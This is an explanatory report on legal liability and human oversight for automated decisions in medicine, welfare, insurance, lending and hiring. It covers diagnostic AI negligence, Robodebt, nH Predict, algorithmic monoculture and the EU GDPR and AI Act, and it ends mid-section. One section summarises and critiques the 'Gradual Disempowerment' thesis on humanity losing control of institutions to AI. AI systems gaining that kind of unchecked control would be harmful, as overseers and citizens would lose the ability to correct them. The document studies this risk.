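The law professors Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau argue that once software is clearly better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, failing to use it will be negligent. They expect hospitals to pay at first for both the software and doctors to check it, then to save money by giving each doctor more cases, until the checks become cursory. When the software does as well alone as with a doctor, they expect the law to stop requiring the doctor.

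Hand's formula leads to the same result. Suppose a radiologist's review costs $40 a scan and prevents one further $200,000 mistake in every 4,000 scans. The review is worth $50 a scan, so the hospital must provide it. If better software reduces the benefit to one mistake in 20,000 scans, the review is worth only $10 a scan and the hospital no longer has to provide it. If the radiologist introduces more errors than he corrects, the review itself could be negligent.

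The rest of the argument concerns the data that later software would need. Diagnostic systems have learned largely from images that specialists labelled. If hospitals no longer employ those specialists, few people will train for the work, and there may be nobody to label images from the next generation of scanners. If software also chooses the treatment, the records will stop showing how well the alternatives work. A system that always recommends a drug for a certain cancer produces no evidence on whether radiotherapy would work better.

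The first steps of this argument are the strongest. Courts required X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology arrived, and software now beats doctors at several kinds of diagnosis. Research on human oversight also suggests that a reviewer can add little to a good system, or make its decisions worse.

The prediction about jobs has less support. Froomkin and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who wanted medical schools to "stop training radiologists now". They also cite a report that the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was at its highest since 2010. Radiologists do more than read scans, and where they are scarce, software may let them handle more patients.

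Whether the software would get worse depends on how future systems learn. An old system can label images for a new one if patients have both kinds of scan, though an extra X-ray or CT scan exposes them to more radiation. A biopsy, or a tumour that appears two years later, can also show whether a diagnosis was right. The language model that outperformed physicians in the Boston emergency department was general-purpose, so systems like it may depend less on specialists' labels.

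The worry is more convincing for treatment, since no amount of data on one drug can show how well another would have worked. But doctors who all follow the same guideline leave the same gap in the data, as Froomkin and colleagues partly concede. Randomised trials can fill it, and they would need doctors to decide only some cases.

Froomkin and colleagues would have the standard of care always require both software and meaningful review by a doctor. They also considered protecting doctors from liability for overruling software unless they are grossly negligent, but feared that this would encourage too many bad overrides. They admit that their solution is expensive and that some patients might not be able to afford the care. If reviewers make more mistakes than they correct, it could also harm today's patients for the sake of better data later.

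### How mock jurors judge doctors

Courts have decided few negligence cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical ones. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two cases, one of them a missed brain bleed like the one above. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used. The share was half when the software also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the software found it but the radiologist did not.

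Information about the software's mistakes helped the radiologist. In the version where both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often scans the software cleared turned out to be abnormal.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published by the same group in March 2026, reports that blame also depended on when the radiologist read the scan. The study told 282 people about a radiologist who overruled a correct warning from the software. When he had read the scan once, after seeing the software's answer, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that he had failed in his duty. When he had read it both before and after seeing the answer, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the second reading from that of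 forming his own view first.

Deciding before consulting the software may also help reviewers catch mistakes, so the legally safer practice could be the medically better one. But radiologists can protect themselves more quickly by agreeing with the software. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this caution subjects patients to unnecessary scans and tests.

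With treatment, some legal scholars feared the opposite. In 2019 Nicholson Price and colleagues suggested that doctors would ignore good but unusual advice from AI, because the law protects those who stick to standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts generally leave the verdict to a jury.

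Each participant read about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy had harmed her. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
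|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the advice was unusual, they gave similar ratings to the doctor who accepted it and the doctor who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their test ruled out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so a smaller difference in either direction is still possible.

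Together, these experiments suggest that fear of lawsuits pushes doctors to agree with software more than to disagree with it. That helps a regulator who wants doctors to use AI, but it also gives doctors a reason to accept recommendations they doubt. But none of the experiments let participants blame the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it, because in each one a patient had already been harmed and was suing the doctor.

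### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking away from the road. But people are bad at monitoring a system that seldom needs their intervention, and Uber had given her that job.

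A radiologist with too many scans to check is in a similar position. Froomkin and colleagues expect doctors to check less carefully as the workload grows, while their liability stays the same. The later phases of Utah's prescription pilot would go further and put a physician's name on renewals no physician had seen.

Blame can also fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to judge invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan. Participants divided the blame among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some blame to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the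 user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

Moving part of an AI's share of the fault to the victim can cost her a lot of money. Suppose she lost $100,000, and a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the company, 20% to the user, 10% to her and 30% to the AI. If the AI's whole share moves to the company, she can recover $90,000. If a third of it moves to her, she can recover $80,000. In some American states, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

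Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting a victim collect her full compensation from any one party that carelessly deployed or used generative AI. This would help her if the blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not if she is blamed herself.

### Makers, insurers and managers

The law could instead make the software's maker pay. Under product liability law, an injured person often doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless if the product was defective. This works better for a faulty pacemaker than for a diagnostic model. American courts may treat software as a service rather than a product, and they make design defects harder to prove than manufacturing defects. It is also unclear whether a model is defective if it misses one bleed in 2,000 scans, the rate its maker warned of.

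The European Union has partly settled who is liable for a wrong automated decision. Its new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. They cover injuries and damaged property but not the cost of a wrongly refused loan.

Compulsory insurance would spare victims from working out who was at fault. Britain chose it for self-driving cars in a 2018 law. If such a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar scheme for diagnostic software could pay patients sooner than a lawsuit would. It would prevent mistakes only if insurers charged more for worse systems, which they cannot do without good data on failures.

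UK regulators can also hold individuals to account. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, a firm must identify who is responsible for each main part of its business. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those parts, regulators can act against the manager responsible if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. Many firms are now in a similar position with AI, since most of those in the Bank of England's survey rely mainly on suppliers' assurances.

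Under the regime, blame falls on someone who had the power to delay the system's launch, rather than on the clerk who used it. None of the firms that responded to Mills argued for changing the regime, although many are still working out how to comply as they automate more. Mills agrees that it still applies but warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. Fining a manager also does not by itself compensate the customer.

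### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no senior official who took responsibility for whether it was lawful. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used a simple formula to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for a longer period. If someone did not provide payslips or other evidence, the system spread the total evenly. For a full year:

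assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while receiving A$550 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose also that the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, which simplifies the actual rules.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
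| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Many people also had to pay a 10% recovery fee, which would add A$585 to a debt she did not owe. The formula was fast and consistent, but it was reliable only for people with a steady income. Many people on benefits had irregular work.

Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually investigated each case. Removing most of that work let the government increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It also shifted the burden of proof to the people under review, who had to find payslips from years earlier or accept the debt. The early letters did not explain averaging clearly. The government sent debt collectors after some people and took other people's tax refunds.

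People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have threatened the whole scheme. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so they helped only the people who had appealed, and averaging continued for another two years.

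In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that one woman's debt, based on averaging, was invalid. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

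A royal commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might be unlawful. But one department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the welfare law, and the senior officials and ministers in charge did not make sure that anyone resolved the question. In 2024, five years after the government gave up averaging, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

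### nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care.

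Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, corrects a common misunderstanding of the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 refusals. As with Medicare Advantage appeals in general, the reversal rate cannot be applied to refusals that nobody challenged. Potter, a former insurance executive and a critic of the industry, also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

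If the documents are accurate, the employees had little discretion, so human review would not have been much of a safeguard. The plaintiffs also allege that the company refused to give patients the tool's reports because they were proprietary. Without the reports, a patient could not tell what to dispute. Appeals seem to have worked for those who made them, but elderly patients need rehabilitation immediately, and few families can pay for it while they wait for an appeal.

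The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). UnitedHealth had promised in those documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win even if the tool was usually right, and the court has not ruled on its accuracy. An insurer could avoid such a claim by leaving that promise out of its documents.

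On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about the tool (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). The documents include records on whether the company designed it to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

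UnitedHealth has since asked to add a defence based on the rates it filed with regulators. In August, nearly three years after the estate sued, the plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

Individual appeals cannot fix a faulty method if the organisation reverses only the decisions that people challenge. Robodebt continued after the tribunal had rejected averaging. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, UnitedHealth kept using the tool even though nine in ten of the refusals that people appealed were overturned. A regulator could require a named manager to investigate, and if necessary suspend, any system whose refusals are overturned so often.

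## Errors shared by everyone who uses the same system

An algorithm's mistakes are harder to escape when more institutions use it. A patient who distrusts her insurer's algorithm can switch insurers, but this helps only if the new insurer uses a different algorithm. Patients have sued both UnitedHealth and its rival Humana over the same one, nH Predict.

### Three lenders, one model

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of good applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model, all three refuse the same 10%. For 1,000 good applicants who each try all three lenders:

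| | Independent mistakes | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 300 | 300 |
| People refused at least once | 271 | 100 |
| People refused by all three | 1 | 100 |

The number of wrong refusals stays the same, but with one model they all fall on 100 people. Each lender is as accurate as before, so a supervisor examining them one at a time would not notice the difference.

Sharing a model also protects lenders from borrowers who shop around and would default. If each of three lenders wrongly approves 10% of the people who would default, such a person who applies to all three has a 27% chance of getting a loan when the lenders' mistakes are independent, but a 10% chance when they share a model.

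Real lenders are somewhere in between, because underwriters who read the same credit files already share some mistakes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap among employers that used pymetrics, a company whose models scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

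Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were turned down for all ten. If the decisions had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate, about 0.02% would have been. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

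Some of the shared rejections may have been correct, since Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance. The earlier experiment used invented applicants, who probably differed less from one another than real ones do and so gave employers less reason to agree.

### How a better algorithm can make decisions worse

A shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that hire from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those left.

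Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's interviewers rank her first 80% of the time, and an algorithm does so 90% of the time. Any mistake, by interviewers or algorithm, ranks her last. If both firms rely on their own interviewers, and the interviewers' mistakes are independent, one of the firms hires her 96% of the time, because the second firm usually hires her when the first does not. If both use the algorithm, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, so she is hired 90% of the time.

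Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. These are its chances of hiring her:

| | Rival uses interviewers | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 48% | 44% |
| Firm uses algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both end up with 45% when they could have had 48%. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that has this effect. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids it, but in this example it would have to find the outstanding candidate more than 96% of the time.

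*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the size of the loss in one model of hiring and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. But a regulator could easily miss the loss, because a trial at one firm, like the experiment with car loans, tests what happens when that firm switches and its rivals do not.

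Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers of a shared algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however employers choose, so a shared algorithm changes only which people miss out. They accept that a shared algorithm leaves more people without a job if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed cut-off. Lenders often use such cut-offs, so the argument applies better to transplants, where the number of organs is limited, than to the three lenders.

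### Language models that fail together

Firms that buy from different suppliers may still share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

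The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas random selection would have left out 0.3%. All 20 employers used the same job description, though, so some applicants were probably unsuitable for all of them.

Leading models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 questions about future events, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

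Using more models does not necessarily prevent shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, although the overlap in errors between pairs of models predicted only about eight. On a multiple-choice science test, however, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. A bank that uses one model to check another should therefore measure how often both fail on the same cases in its own work, rather than assume that a model from a second supplier provides an independent check.

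### The kidney formula

American medicine shared one mistake in estimating kidney function for more than 20 years. Doctors use a formula that converts the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which is normally above 90 in younger adults. Patients on the transplant list start building up waiting time, a major factor in their priority, when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis.

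From 1999, a widely used formula for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients, and a later one multiplied it by 1.159. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were. The adjustment came from a false theory about creatinine and studies with few Black patients, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

The later formula raised an unadjusted eGFR of 19 to 22 for a Black patient (19 × 1.159). The transplant network used the same two figures in its example (Poff, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, 2022). A white patient with that blood test could start building up waiting time immediately, but a Black patient who was not on dialysis had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.

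The network barred race-adjusted formulas from 27 July 2022, but this did not restore the waiting time patients had already lost. At first it planned to let hospitals choose whether to apply for corrections. Most commenters wanted hospitals to be required to apply, so that a patient's place on the list would not depend on whether their hospital volunteered. The final rule took effect on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had a year to search their records and request corrections for the Black patients on their lists.

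More than 21,000 patients gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then gradually declined. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, which suggests the policy caused the rise. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with corrected waiting times had received a kidney.

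The correction gave fewer than a third of Black candidates any additional waiting time, partly because some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and perhaps because some hospitals could not search old records thoroughly. At one hospital, only 109 of 274 eligible patients gained waiting time; 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results and nine had died, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

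### The liver score

Until 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In March of that year, a national scheme began matching most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients. Its Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver than without it, whereas the MELD score measures only urgency. The benefit score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info.

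The score counts only the first five years after a transplant, because the designers had no longer-term data. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 40 more years with a new liver and two without it, while a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with it and one without it. The real gains are 38 and 11 years, but the five-year limit reduces them to three and four, so the older patient comes first.

Predictions based on blood tests from patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, combined with representative synthetic data, show a similar pattern. The two age groups had equally severe liver disease.

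| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, both groups' predicted survival is close to the limit of 1,826 days, so the difference in scores depends almost entirely on how soon patients are predicted to die without one. Older patients may really be in more danger at the same level of liver disease, but short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may also have made the predictions less accurate.

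According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked in April 2025 for a review of how the score treats age. They also wanted it to consider quality of life. "I wasn't living; I was existing," said one patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years on the list.

The groups accepted that fewer people had died waiting since the scheme began. Official figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* found that 6–12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10–11% before the scheme. The review also describes a nationwide error. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared as possible recipients.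 Staff removed the change eight days later.

According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a draft official review in September 2025 recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted factor and that patients should be able to appeal. The review also found that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant has since been studying how the recommendations would affect patients.

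Some younger patients could get a liver outside the formula, because transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants under the scheme. PSC Support calls this route a "lifeline" for some patients and wants to keep it until a new formula has proved fair. Having a second route limits the harm from the formula's mistakes, but it brings back the differences between hospitals that a national formula is supposed to remove.

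### Finding and fixing a shared mistake

One defence of shared formulas is that they can be corrected for everyone at once. The kidney rule supports this, because the ban applied to every transplant hospital on the same day. Hospitals could also recalculate any old results they had kept, whereas nobody could have rerun the judgements of thousands of doctors.

A shared system can also make mistakes easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to trace when results depend on a single ranking. In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. They could do this because one company held the records of 156 employers and agreed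 to share them.

But central correction can be slow. The race adjustment lasted 23 years, and MELD's disadvantage for women lasted 21. The 2019 change to the UK liver scheme took days to reverse, probably because it was plainly a technical fault. A bias in the formula itself is harder to fix, because people have to find it, agree that it is unfair and agree on a replacement. A regulator that requires a formula could speed this up by publishing results for different groups and setting a deadline for making agreed changes.

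### Herding and shared suppliers

In financial markets, firms can harm one another by acting alike even if none of them makes a mistake. A fund that sells when prices become volatile may be sensibly protecting its investors. But if hundreds of funds use similar models, their sales push prices down further and trigger more selling.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also worried that a weakness in a widely used model could make many firms misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. This has happened without modern AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who wrote that in the 2008 crisis "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

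An outage or cyberattack at a shared supplier could also stop many banks from working. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, drew attention to the small number of companies that provide AI models, chips and cloud computing. The next month, European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, which brought them under direct oversight.

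By October 2026 supervisors were questioning banks more closely, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). American regulators wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, while the Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressed banks to improve their recovery plans. The article's sources also said outside technology providers needed more attention.

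The evidence for dependence on suppliers is stronger than the evidence for herding by AI. British financial firms already rely heavily on outside suppliers, but few expect AI agents to trade for them within a year. Regulators can add to both risks. The HKMA left the choice of software to banks, but a bank in a hurry to submit a plan may choose whatever its competitors use. HUD made one scorecard compulsory for most FHA loans, so an applicant who gets a "Refer" cannot avoid it by trying another FHA lender. The applicant still gets a second chance through manual underwriting, which does not depend on the scorecard.

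### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions through many separate decisions to hand work to AI, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Organisations that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that did not. Economic power would also bring political influence, which would make the change harder to reverse. In the worst case, Kulveit and colleagues think, humanity could permanently lose control of its future or even die out.

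Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force in history, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as political opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before it happens, so the future is likely to include conflict and reversals.

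Financial and health regulators have little influence over most of this, including who pays taxes and how culture changes, but they do affect the pressure to delegate to AI. FinCEN's proposal would give banks a reason to use AI beyond its commercial value, and WISeR makes an AI-assisted review a condition of payment for some treatments. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that companies and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The possible loss of skill among Polish endoscopists is a small-scale version of that concern, although those doctors still controlled every examination.

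The political record so far fits Jedlička's objection better. California's voters rejected risk scores for bail, and a House committee voted to stop funding WISeR. But opposition does not always succeed quickly. Robodebt continued for two years after a tribunal member began ruling against its method. In finance, very few British firms give AI agents much autonomy, so there is little evidence yet that competition is forcing them to give up control. A regulator could watch for that by asking firms each year which decisions they could still make without their AI systems, and testing their answers.

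## Laws that keep a person in the decision

Some laws slow the transfer of decisions to algorithms by guaranteeing a role for a person. A few require a person to act before a refusal takes effect, but most require a person's involvement only if the applicant or patient asks for a review afterwards.

Two examples help to compare these laws. In the first, a bank's software turns down the woman who wants to borrow £8,000 to replace her car. In the second, a health insurer's software turns down a doctor's request for coverage of an MRI scan of a man's knee.

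### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

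An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* explains that the safeguards include the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

A bank that relies on the contract exception can therefore refuse the car loan automatically, and must involve a person in the decision only if the woman asks. The insurer faces a stricter test because it uses health data, and needs either the man's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If an employee really makes the decision in either case, Article 22 does not apply.

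### When a score is the decision

That last point gave lenders an easy way to avoid the law. A credit agency could calculate a score automatically and say it had decided nothing, while the lender could say its staff had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

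The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have no duty to say. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained.

The judgment does not define "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with low scores, and an employee signs every decision. If one lender refuses 990 and the other 700, the first looks much more like the lender in the SCHUFA case, whatever its employees do before they sign.

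The test is therefore based on how a lender treats many applicants, which is harder to fake than a signature on one file. But it cannot distinguish staff who follow a score blindly from staff who check each case and find the score is nearly always right.

In February 2025 the court added a duty to explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough.

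### A proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed, but the EU is negotiating an amendment. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission's text would have listed the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

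Member states were also wary. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, their first compromise draft dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a second draft in April 2026 kept the prohibition but clarified the contract exception. Under that draft, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

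This matters to the bank because its staff could assess an £8,000 loan by hand, so on a strict reading automation is never necessary for one. The April wording would remove that argument, but the woman would still have the right to ask for a person.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

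### Oversight of the system under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, the overseer should also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

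Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people normally have to confirm a match. A bank could probably comply by having a trained employee monitor thousands of automated loans, with the ability to intervene. That role is close to the observer on the five-level scale of autonomy. The woman with the car might never have a person look at her case unless she used her rights under Article 22 or the consumer credit directive.

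The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Its high-risk list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. For health insurance, the list covers setting prices and assessing risk but not deciding claims, so a private insurer's system for refusing scans may fall outside it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and member states agreed a new timetable in May. The amendment took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until then, there can be no evidence on whether Article 14 improves oversight.

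### Britain permits more automation

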